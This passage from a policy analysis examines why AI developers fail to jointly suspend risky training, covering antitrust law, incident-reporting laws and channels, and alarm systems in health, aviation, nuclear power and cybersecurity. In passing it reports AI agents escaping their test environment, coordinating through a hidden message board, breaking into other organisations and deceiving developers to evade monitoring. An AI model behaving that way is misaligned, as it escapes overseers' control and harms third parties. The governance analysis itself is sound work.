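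A safety defence might not help. When engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might treat a carefully monitored AI pause more charitably, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. Courts have also declined to apply the *per se* rule to sports leagues, which couldn't exist unless competing teams agreed on some rules. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who don't have to follow federal policy.

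On 21 September 2026, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the possible expense of paying subscribers. The heads of all four had publicly supported a slower pace nine days before the report. Felstead's analysis suggests that companies would break no law by deciding separately to slow down, so such a case should depend on whether there was an agreement, express or implied.

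To add the possible cost of a lawsuit to the example, let c be the legal cost that each developer expects if both suspend under an agreement. The confidence that A needs then rises to 6/(10 − g − c), so a legal cost of 2 increases it as much as a private gain of 2 does. If c exceeds 4, both developers are better off without the agreement, so a large c doesn't create a prisoner's dilemma.

Sharing information carries less legal risk than agreeing to stop work. US courts generally judge such sharing under the rule of reason, although exchanging prices or release plans can help prove collusion. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and Felstead presents this as a model for further cooperation. The tests also show that competition law doesn't prevent all cooperation on safety between rivals.

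### Proposed safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects specified conduct from legal action. Felstead proposes legislation modelled on US frameworks for joint research and information sharing, as well as clearer guidance from regulators. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and limits damages if the parties notify the government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that exchanged information about cyber threats. Both laws would be better models for sharing incident reports than for an agreement to stop work.

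Regulators could act sooner than Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into new ones. Felstead wants the agencies to state in new guidelines when the rule of reason could apply to a pause. But guidelines wouldn't prevent states or private plaintiffs from suing. He thinks a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would be the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term.

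Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Judging by the headline, the administration suspected them of trying to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) also dismiss the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. One position in the debate hosted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is that no exemption is needed because courts can already recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation.

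Felstead opposes a general exemption, and the running example gives a reason to agree with him. A broad exemption would lower c for a joint suspension after a real incident, but also for an agreement to delay products when there was no danger. Protection that applied only after an independent evaluator had confirmed an incident would keep most of the benefit and be much harder to abuse.

### One body of evidence, several thresholds

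Developers may also fail to act together because they disagree about whether the same evidence is alarming or routine. Mengesha lists companies' different scales: Anthropic has had AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has High and Critical risk levels, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Government definitions can also differ from those companies use. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, whereas Anthropic uses the term in its ordinary sense and deals with the legal definition separately.

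Even one company can find its own threshold hard to define. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research refers, among other things, to a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in overall capabilities, because readers could have taken it to mean researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold isn't met if AI tools greatly speed up research while other factors hold overall progress steady.

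In an example from the policy, ordinary progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, and progress at double that rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Suppose that AI tools double researchers' productivity, but a shortage of chips keeps progress at ninefold. A company that measured productivity would raise the alarm and Anthropic wouldn't, even if they shared all their data.

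Two Anthropic documents from November show how this can confuse a rival. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares a system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, with a securities filing dated one day later. The system card says Anthropic doesn't consider its newest model to have met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The filing says the company has met it, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner notes that both can be true, since the card is about a single model and the filing is about where research is heading. But the same threshold determines which models count as "highly capable", and therefore when Anthropic's promises to delay apply. A rival relying on those promises would have to decide which document to follow.

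### Telling overlapping explanations apart

These explanations overlap, and a failure to act together may have no single cause. Suppose A is 75% confident that B will suspend, would gain 1.5 by continuing while B suspends, and expects a legal cost of 1.5 from acting together. A would need to be 86% confident to suspend, so it waits. It would suspend if either the private gain or the legal cost disappeared, which would lower the threshold to 71%, or if its confidence rose to 90%. Doubt, self-interest and the law are each necessary for this failure, so fixing any one of them would prevent it.

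However, that stops being true when the private gain is large. If g is 7, neither certainty that B will suspend nor a complete safe harbour will persuade A to suspend. A penalty of more than 3 for continuing alone could, but it would only restore the coordination game. With a penalty of 5 and no legal cost, A would still need to be 75% sure that B will suspend. Common knowledge can therefore become essential once a penalty exists, even if it was useless before.

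The best evidence would be what a company does once it can verify that its rivals have stopped. Anthropic's pause on releases offers a limited test. If competitors hold back comparable models, they may have been waiting for someone else to go first. If they hurry to win Anthropic's customers, the number of customers who switch would help to measure g. A few days' evidence isn't enough to tell which is happening, and rivals may change a release date for technical reasons of their own.

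Internal documents could show whether a company had prepared to suspend. If the company was in a prisoner's dilemma, they might also include a forecast of how many customers it would gain from a rival's pause. The antitrust suit could reveal some of this if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand documents.

An evaluator could separate honest disagreement from self-interest by giving several companies the same anonymised incident logs and asking each whether the logs justify suspending training. Companies that define an alarm differently would disagree about the logs. A company that called the anonymous incident an alarm but treated a similar one of its own as routine would probably be protecting its interests.

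Companies' requests to governments are weaker evidence. Amodei proposes legislation that includes speed limits on AI progress, which suggests he doesn't expect promises alone to hold. But a legal requirement would also solve the antitrust problem, so a company might want one even if it trusted its rivals. A narrow safe harbour without penalties would be more informative, because it would let companies make firm agreements without changing their private gains. If they then agreed on the danger and still failed to suspend together, conflicting interests would be the most likely reason.

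## The reporting channels that exist and what they let each party know about the others

A developer whose agents have escaped can tell a government, its rivals or the public, and in some places the law requires it to tell somebody. Its choice affects what other developers can know about the incident and about one another. Five questions help to compare the channels:

- Who must report, and who may?
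- Who receives the report, and how soon?
- Do the recipients know who else received it?
- Do they share definitions and severity levels?
- Have they agreed on a response in advance?

The last three matter most to A and B, because each concerns a different doubt. Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that B has received a report, an 80% chance that B would then class the incident as serious, and an 80% chance that B would suspend training over a serious incident. A's confidence that B will suspend is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%, just short of the 60% it needs. If A knew that B had the report, its confidence would rise to 64%. A common severity scale or an agreed response would instead remove one of the other doubts and raise it to 72%. A channel can therefore deliver nearly every report and still leave both developers without enough confidence to act.

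### Between developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the main channel between rival developers. Its member firms signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Six companies have taken part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

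Members can share three kinds of information: flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safety rules); threats from people who want to steal or tamper with models; and evidence of dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to act autonomously. A finding that a training method produces agents that escape would probably qualify.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The nine permitted uses include improving safeguards, designing safety tests and preparing for incidents, so B could use A's warning to make its own training safer. But the list doesn't include agreeing with A on when to stop, and the members' lawyers would probably resist adding it because the Forum designed the arrangement partly to comply with antitrust law.

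The Forum separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions. Incident reporting follows a particular event and usually runs one way, from a company to an authority. Incident response means containing the damage. The affected developer's teams lead it and may bring in lawyers, technical consultants, security contractors and government agencies. The Forum doesn't list rival developers among them, so its scheme doesn't provide for developers to respond jointly.

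Whether a warning becomes common knowledge among the members depends on how they share it. If every item goes to all six companies, and they all know this, sharing through the Forum comes close to the evaluator's conference call with A and B. If members share in pairs, they could end up like the developers in Chwe's square, who each had two willing contacts and still didn't act.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, though it gives no examples. Within months, four of the six firms (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) had publicly acknowledged that their agents had broken into other organisations. It isn't clear whether any of them warned the others first. The pilot leaves out SpaceXAI and every Chinese developer, so a member that shares a warning can't assume all its rivals have it. The Forum is working to include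 more developers and explore sharing with governments.

### Reports that the law requires

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that only China and the European Union had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. China's 2023 rules require companies to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

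The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, turns that phrase into deadlines. As published in July 2025, the code sets these limits for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

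| What the model contributed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| **Serious disruption of critical infrastructure** | 2 days |
| **A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model** | 5 days |
| **A death** | 10 days |
| **Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment** | 15 days |

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, so OpenAI's rivals would have learned nothing from the notification itself.

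California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law exempts these reports from public records requests. The office may share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but it has no duty to inform other developers. From 2027 it must publish an annual summary that combines the reports and removes names, so other developers might learn, many months late, that some developer had reported an incident.

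New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

A single incident could therefore oblige A to write to Brussels, Sacramento and Albany on three different timetables. It may also be reportable in one place and not another, so an authority that hears from A can't assume that the other two have. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that such differences leave gaps in how jurisdictions identify, assess and share risks, and that escalation has to come early enough for cross-border coordination to help. Fifteen days may be too long, since the attack on Hugging Face was over in about three.

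These deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the problem. For the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, a 15-day limit would have started about two months after the event.

An authority can know more about developers A and B than they know about each other. If both report escapes linked to the same training method, officials in California can see the pattern. Each developer may still think it is the only one with the problem, and the law does not require the officials to correct that belief.

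### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face incident

California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, GovAI notes. The definitions in SB 53 suggest why. The law as signed recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
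- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the scale of such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

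OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the agents didn't injure anybody. The fourth kind comes closest, since the agents used a hidden message board and broke out of their test environment. It applies only if the agents deceived OpenAI and the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and officials presumably didn't conclude that both were true.

Most of these definitions require harm to have already happened. That makes sense for a law meant to hold companies responsible, but a warning is most useful to a rival before anyone gets hurt. The federal definition of a control incident is much broader and applies even if the agent's actions affect nobody outside the company. It would probably have covered what OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

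GovAI makes seven recommendations for fixing these laws. Two would extend the duty to report to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use, and to near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. These changes would mostly reduce ignorance, which explains much of the delay in the 2026 cases.

GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must keep and require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Better tracing might have saved three days in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face each held half the evidence. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, which could narrow disagreements about severity, and trials of safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

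The last of the seven recommendations is that developers plan how to fix failures, that someone check they have done so, and that the lessons be shared across the industry. It is the only one that would regularly carry information from one developer to another. However, lessons usually come after an investigation, and METR's took four weeks from its first day at OpenAI to publication. That is soon enough to help a rival avoid the same fault, but probably too late for a joint suspension.

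### The White House demand and the federal guidance

The US government took a firmer line in October 2026, after Anthropic told it about the visa applications one of its models had submitted. On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". The officials in charge called this "not optional", according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), but they didn't specify a penalty.

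Six days later the task force held its first official meeting, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The officials discussed no new laws or rules. They put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

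The demand was public, so every developer knows that its rivals have heard it too. That makes the rule close to common knowledge, but it doesn't give developers common knowledge of any report. The task force did tell Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". If companies applied that standard consistently, each could learn something from a rival's silence.

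Suppose there is a 20% chance that B has an incident in a given month. If developers publicly disclose 90% of their incidents, a month without news lowers A's estimate that B had one to about 2%. If they disclose 30%, it lowers the estimate only to about 15%. A demand for disclosure that carries no penalties may produce a rate closer to 30%.

The day after the meeting, NIST (the US standards agency), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is now the government's term for advanced AI. The detailed guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. Three concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

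The guidance also asks each organisation to open a channel for outsiders to report incidents to it. An intrusion victim that suspects a developer's agents would then know whom to ask. Few earlier arrangements provide a way to warn a developer.

The agencies gave the industry shared definitions of a control incident and a near miss, but Hoefer points out that this federal effort and the task force's cover overlapping but different sets of events. Under the agencies' definitions, an agent that misbehaves because an attacker tricked it does not count as the source of a control incident, whereas Michael's system is meant to include jailbreaks. A developer who hears that a rival has reported "an incident" will therefore need to ask which kind.

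The lack of a shared severity scale is a bigger gap. The guidance calls for each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leaves further work on scoring for later. A might therefore rate an escape as 4 out of 5 while B rates an identical one as 2. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May workshop with more than 400 participants, also lists information sharing and clearer coordination roles as areas for future work.

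The agencies ask organisations to write down in advance what they will do in defined scenarios, and to build ways to stop agents quickly. They also want company executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). These plans would make a company's response more predictable. But each plan covers only one company, and other parties can't rely on a plan they haven't seen.

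The government has since moved towards encouraging companies to report. In mid-November the task force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months in return for voluntary reports, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar memo from the administration. Lower liability should bring the government more reports, but it doesn't give developers a way to see what the others have reported.

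### Public disclosures and embedded evaluators

A public statement is the simplest way to inform every rival at once. In September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' unintended behaviour, including new ways for models to act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

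When OpenAI publishes a case under this framework, Anthropic can read it and can be fairly sure that Google can too. However, OpenAI sets the rules, decides which cases qualify and can revise its timetable, so rivals can't safely assume that nothing has gone wrong when it publishes nothing. A promise to publish quickly would be more informative if an outside evaluator could confirm that OpenAI had kept it.

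Evaluators working inside the companies might alert developers to a shared problem. METR, which works at both Anthropic and OpenAI and can publish within limits, could discover that both have the same problem before either knows about the other's. Confidentiality would probably prevent METR from telling them privately, but it could inform both at once by publishing a report.

Johnson reports that critics object that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established cybersecurity firms. A small group helps coordination in one way, because an evaluator that works at several companies can compare their incidents using the same standard. But a mistake by that evaluator could mislead several developers.

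Anyone can also submit reports to independent databases such as the AI Incident Database. These databases are completely public, but Wei and Heim find that their reports often lack the details people need to learn from an incident, and that the databases lack support from industry and government. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. A developer has little reason to assume that its rivals have read a particular entry, so publishing a report there may create less common knowledge than one would expect.

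### International efforts

Governments and companies made a broader promise on 9 November 2026 in the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Élysée, the French president's office. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted a copy the next day as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. The companies include Hugging Face and three from the Frontier Model Forum's pilot, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pilot's other three companies, Amazon, Google and Meta, were not on the list on that date, and neither were the United States and China.

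The signatories describe rapid alert systems as "essential" for preventing risks from spreading and formulating "collective responses to emerging threats". They "recognize the value of" agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, and they see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". But the text sets no deadline, names no recipient and defines no severity level at which anyone must act.

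Even so, the declaration goes further than the laws by explicitly including sharing between AI companies and by connecting alerts to joint action. It also covers "precursor signals of serious harm", which could include near misses. Developers separately commit to having mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training. Each signatory should therefore be able to stop, but the text doesn't specify when several of them would stop together.

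On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot for sharing information about AI incidents at a virtual meeting that involved the European Commission and 22 countries. Interested countries would agree on common incident categories and on what information to share, then explore how to collect and exchange it securely before considering a wider framework. AsiaOne reports that Wong wants to include failures and near misses that users encounter, even if they don't trigger existing reporting rules.

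The common categories would help with the fourth question. But if the exchange is between governments, A can't warn B, a developer in another country, directly. A tells its own government, which tells B's government, which tells B. If each step works 90% of the time, B receives the warning 73% of the time. If each works 80% of the time, B receives it only 51% of the time, and A can't be confident enough to suspend in the running example, even if B always acts on the warnings it receives. The pilot would support a joint response better if governments told the original reporter when its warning had arrived.

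Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, could allow leading companies to set up a similar body to regulate its own members on safety and security. Such a body could give the three rivals the common severity scale they lack, but developers outside it might reasonably suspect that its standards favoured its founders.

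China's plans are less clear. Its authorities are extending the country's emergency framework (prevention, warning, response and recovery) to advanced AI, but *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (November 2025) found that concrete mechanisms for the prevention and warning phases were still under development. An American developer deciding whether to suspend a training method therefore has little basis for judging what its Chinese rivals know.

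### The case for confidentiality

Confidential reports make common knowledge harder to reach, but there are good reasons for them, including candour. Hoefer notes that the details that make an incident report useful, such as what the engineers knew and when, could also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. Without confidentiality, a company may therefore write a vaguer report or look less hard for incidents.

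Wei and Heim describe this as a conflict between learning and accountability, because people have to report freely for a system to support learning, but accountability requires being able to punish them. Few systems in the safety-critical industries they reviewed try to do both, and they suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose. The White House arrangement shows the difficulty, since the task force threatened companies in October and was reportedly offering them protection by November.

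Reporting channels can also undermine one another. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing a concern can trigger a legal duty to report it. A law meant to inform the government could then reduce what companies know about their rivals.

Security is another reason. A report that describes exactly how an agent escaped may help attackers, or other agents, do the same. Developers also need time to fix weaknesses. But these risks come mostly from the technical details. A notice that an escape has happened, with its severity and the type of training involved, would help attackers much less.

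The third argument concerns false alarms. The Forum fears that broad definitions would produce so many minor reports that serious incidents would be hard to spot, and that short deadlines would force companies to report before they understood what had happened. Even honest early reports can get important facts wrong or leave them out. When Hugging Face published its first notice, for example, it could not identify the model that had attacked it.

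The running example shows how forwarding more reports could make them less useful. With its payoffs, an alarm is worth acting on only if it is real more than a third of the time. Suppose an authority forwards ten serious reports a year and eight of them justify a suspension, so developers should take them seriously. If the authority also forwards 40 near misses, four of which justify a suspension, then only 12 of the 50 messages, or 24%, justify one. Developers that can't tell serious reports from near misses would do better to ignore them all.

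The Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses and GovAI wants mandatory reports of them, but these positions conflict less than they seem to. A law can require companies to report near misses to an authority without requiring the authority to raise an alarm about each one. The authority can study the reports for patterns and reserve alarms for the highest level of severity, if everyone uses the same levels.

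A warning kept from the public can still be shared among developers. If an authority sent a warning to a fixed list of companies, and each could see the list, the warning could become close to common knowledge among them without reaching journalists or attackers. Cybersecurity agencies already mark documents to show how widely recipients may share them, and the October guidance carries a mark that allows unlimited sharing. Such a mark shows who may see a document, but not who has read it.

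### How the channels compare

The three laws and the warning system that the White House is building send confidential reports up to a single authority, which spreads knowledge of an incident without making it common knowledge. In the Frontier Model Forum, rivals share information with each other, and anyone can read the disclosures by OpenAI and evaluators. Developers already have ways to make an incident widely known if they want to.

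The last column of the table shows the more consistent weakness, which is that these arrangements don't commit several developers to a particular action when a warning reaches a particular level. Even if A and B received the same report at the same moment, agreed on its severity and knew all this about each other, both waiting would still be a stable outcome.

| Channel | Who reports | Who receives it, and how soon | Do recipients know who else has it? | Shared definitions and severity levels | Agreed joint response |
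|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum** | Member developers, voluntarily | Other members, on a continuing basis | Yes, if every item goes to every member | Three categories of information | None |
| **EU AI Act and code** | Developers of the most powerful models, by law | AI Office and some national authorities; 2 to 15 days under the code | Rivals learn nothing from the report itself | Legal definition, with deadlines by type of harm | None |
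| **California, SB 53** | Frontier developers, by law | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; an authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk | Rivals see only an annual summary | Four kinds of incident, mostly defined by harm | None |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Large developers, by law from 2027 | State office within 72 hours | Rivals learn nothing from the report itself | Set by state law | None |
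| **NIST, NSA and CISA guidance** | Organisations that train or test agents, voluntarily | Affected parties, the government and the public | Yes, for what companies publish | Common definitions; each organisation scores severity | Each organisation plans its own |
| **White House demand** | All AI companies; no stated penalty | The government, affected parties and the public, "immediately" | Only if the company also publishes | Wider than the federal guidance, since it includes jailbreaks | None |
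| **OpenAI's framework** | OpenAI, voluntarily | The public, on OpenAI's timetable | Yes, once published | OpenAI's own | None |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Evaluators, within their agreements | The public, after any redactions | Yes, once published | The evaluator's own | None |
| **Paris declaration** | Companies and governments that signed | One another; "timely" | Not settled | An aim to align classification | An aim, with no agreed action |
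| **Singapore's pilot (proposed)** | Participating countries | One another; timing not settled | Not settled | Common categories proposed | None |

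## Alarm systems in other industries and the designs proposed for AI

AI has channels for reporting incidents but no agreed joint response to the reports. Health agencies, aviation regulators, nuclear operators and software companies have exchanged warnings for decades, so their records show what recipients do once everyone has received a warning.

### Health: an alarm that every government heard

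The International Health Regulations, which have 197 member states, separate reporting an outbreak from raising the alarm. A government that detects an outbreak assesses whether it has a serious impact, is unusual or unexpected, could spread internationally, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of its assessment. WHO generally keeps the notification from other governments until the outbreak meets further conditions, such as confirmed international spread.

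WHO's director-general raises the alarm by declaring the outbreak a public health emergency of international concern, after consulting the affected country and a committee of experts. The recommendations that come with the declaration are not binding. Mengesha credits the regulations with creating common knowledge through mandatory, time-limited escalation. This fairly describes the declaration, but a confidential notification doesn't create common knowledge among governments.

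WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, when 19 countries had reported cases. Its committee said that countries could still interrupt the spread by finding and isolating cases, tracing contacts and promoting social distancing. Most governments did little until March. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response, in *COVID-19* (2021), called February "a lost month". It said countries delayed because most did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because "wait and see" looked less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain.

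Neither reason involves doubt about what other governments knew. Many of the recommended measures would have protected a country whatever its neighbours did, so this was only partly a failure of joint action. The governments that responded early had often been through an earlier epidemic. After SARS in 2003, several Asian countries had set up clear command structures for the next outbreak, and they quickly adapted their existing plans.

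Governments were much quicker to restrict travel, but they did not coordinate. Grépin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The adoption of international travel measures during the first year*, found that over 60% of WHO's member states had adopted some travel measure, such as screening or restrictions, before the declaration. WHO did not recommend travel restrictions, but about half of its members eventually closed their borders completely. Eaton and Humphreys (2020), in *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response*, describe an Omani health official who passed on WHO's advice to a government committee on 3 February. Half an hour after leaving the meeting, he learned that Oman was suspending flights to and from China.

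Grépin and colleagues point out that travel restrictions also penalise the country that raises the alarm, which can discourage prompt and open reporting. An AI developer would face the same problem if customers moved to a rival after it reported an escaped agent. A suspension that applies to every developer using the method does less harm to the one that reports the problem.

Amendments in force since 19 September 2025 add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to an emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

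- it has spread widely across several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid and coordinated international action.

In 2020 many governments acted only after WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March. The word had no legal force then, but the amendments give it some. By that date, however, 118,000 cases had been reported in 114 countries, so governments may have been responding more to the number of cases than to the word. The new level also does not require every government to take a fixed set of measures. Member states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the existing emergency level, where a warning would leave the most time to prepare.

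The first declaration under the amended rules came on 17 May 2026, for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda with eight laboratory-confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones, according to Global Health Data Governance Watch's *Monthly global health data governance strategic brief* (2026). The director-general did not call it a pandemic emergency, so the higher level remained untested. Five days after the declaration, the expert committee issued recommendations tailored to each country's exposure.

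### Aviation: groundings without a common announcer

No single authority can ground an aircraft type worldwide. Each national regulator controls its own airspace and airlines, and by custom most defer to the regulator of the country where the aircraft was designed. For the Boeing 737 MAX, that was the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the suspected fault. Regulators around the world knew of the order, and the aircraft kept flying. An internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. This analysis became public only a year later, so other regulators had the warning but not the best available estimate of how serious the danger was.

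A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

| Date | Regulators |
|---|---|
| **11 March** | China and Indonesia ground the aircraft; the FAA tells other regulators that it remains airworthy |
| **12 March** | Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union's regulator suspend flights |
| **13 March** | Canada grounds the aircraft, citing satellite data on the flight path; the United States follows within hours |

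Nearly the whole fleet was grounded within three days, although the most authoritative regulator had advised against it. The groundings resemble the staged networks Chwe describes, in which a few parties act first and the rest follow once they see this. Each public grounding made it harder for the remaining regulators to explain why they were waiting.

Imitation may explain only part of this, because new evidence also arrived during those days. Canada and the United States both cited satellite data that linked the two crashes. Aviation regulators also had an easier decision than developers A and B. A country that grounds an aircraft protects people in its own airspace even if no other country follows, and it doesn't give its airlines' rivals a lasting technological lead.

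### Nuclear power: one scale and different responses

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation before Moscow announced the accident. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify others at once, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if an accident might release dangerous radiation across a border. The convention is meant to make sure other governments know about an accident, but it leaves each of them to decide how to respond.

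The agency's International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, introduced in 1990, provides a common set of terms for severity. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Mengesha argues that people who share such a vocabulary don't have to renegotiate what words mean during a crisis.

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 showed the limits of this. Japanese authorities first rated it at level 4, raised the rating to 5 within a week, and raised it to 7 only a month after the accident began. The country where an accident happens does the rating, often before anyone has good measurements. Governments also drew different conclusions. Japan evacuated people within 20 km of the plant, while the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 km away. Germany took its oldest reactors offline within days, but most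 other countries kept theirs running.

Some differences in response were reasonable, since German reactors do not face tsunamis. But the scale was designed to inform the public how serious an event is, and operators use separate emergency categories to decide on evacuations. An AI severity scale without actions attached to its levels would have the same limitation. A and B could agree that an escape was a level 4 and still have no reason to expect each other to stop training.

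### Cybersecurity: acting on an agreed date

Since the late 1990s, companies in banking, energy and other US sectors have run information-sharing and analysis centres. Members send a centre details of attacks, and it passes them on to the others, often without naming the victim. Most of the advice the centres give is about steps each member can take alone, such as blocking an address, so they mainly help by telling members about threats they didn't know about.

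Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is closer to a joint response. Someone who finds a flaw in software tells the maker privately, and the two agree on a publication date that leaves time for a fix. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days. Agreeing on a date helps keep either side from stalling the other indefinitely.

Timing matters more when a flaw affects several makers' products. The first company to release a fix protects its own customers, but attackers can study the fix to learn how to attack everyone else's. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found such a flaw in the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Engineers from several organisations met at Microsoft in March and chose a release date. On 8 July, Microsoft, Cisco and other suppliers released their fixes together. Kaminsky planned to withhold the details for another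 month, but they leaked after 13 days.

This is the clearest success among these cases, and conditions were favourable. The group was small, every supplier wanted the flaw fixed, and none had to give up its product while it waited. Larger groups also find it harder to keep secrets. In January 2018, chip and software companies had to disclose the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws six days before the agreed date because outsiders had begun to work them out.

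Organisations don't always install a security fix when it is released. In March 2017, Microsoft released one for the weakness that the WannaCry attack exploited two months later. England's National Health Service had warned its organisations to install it, but the attack still disrupted many of them. The UK's National Audit Office found that the health department had no formal way to check whether local organisations had followed the advice. Each organisation could have protected itself without the others, so the system was missing a check on whether they had acted.

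| Alarm | Who raised it | Date for action | Response agreed beforehand | What recipients did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COVID-19, January 2020** | WHO's director-general | None | None; advice only | Most governments waited until March |
| **737 MAX, March 2019** | Each regulator for itself | None | None | Nearly all grounded it within three days |
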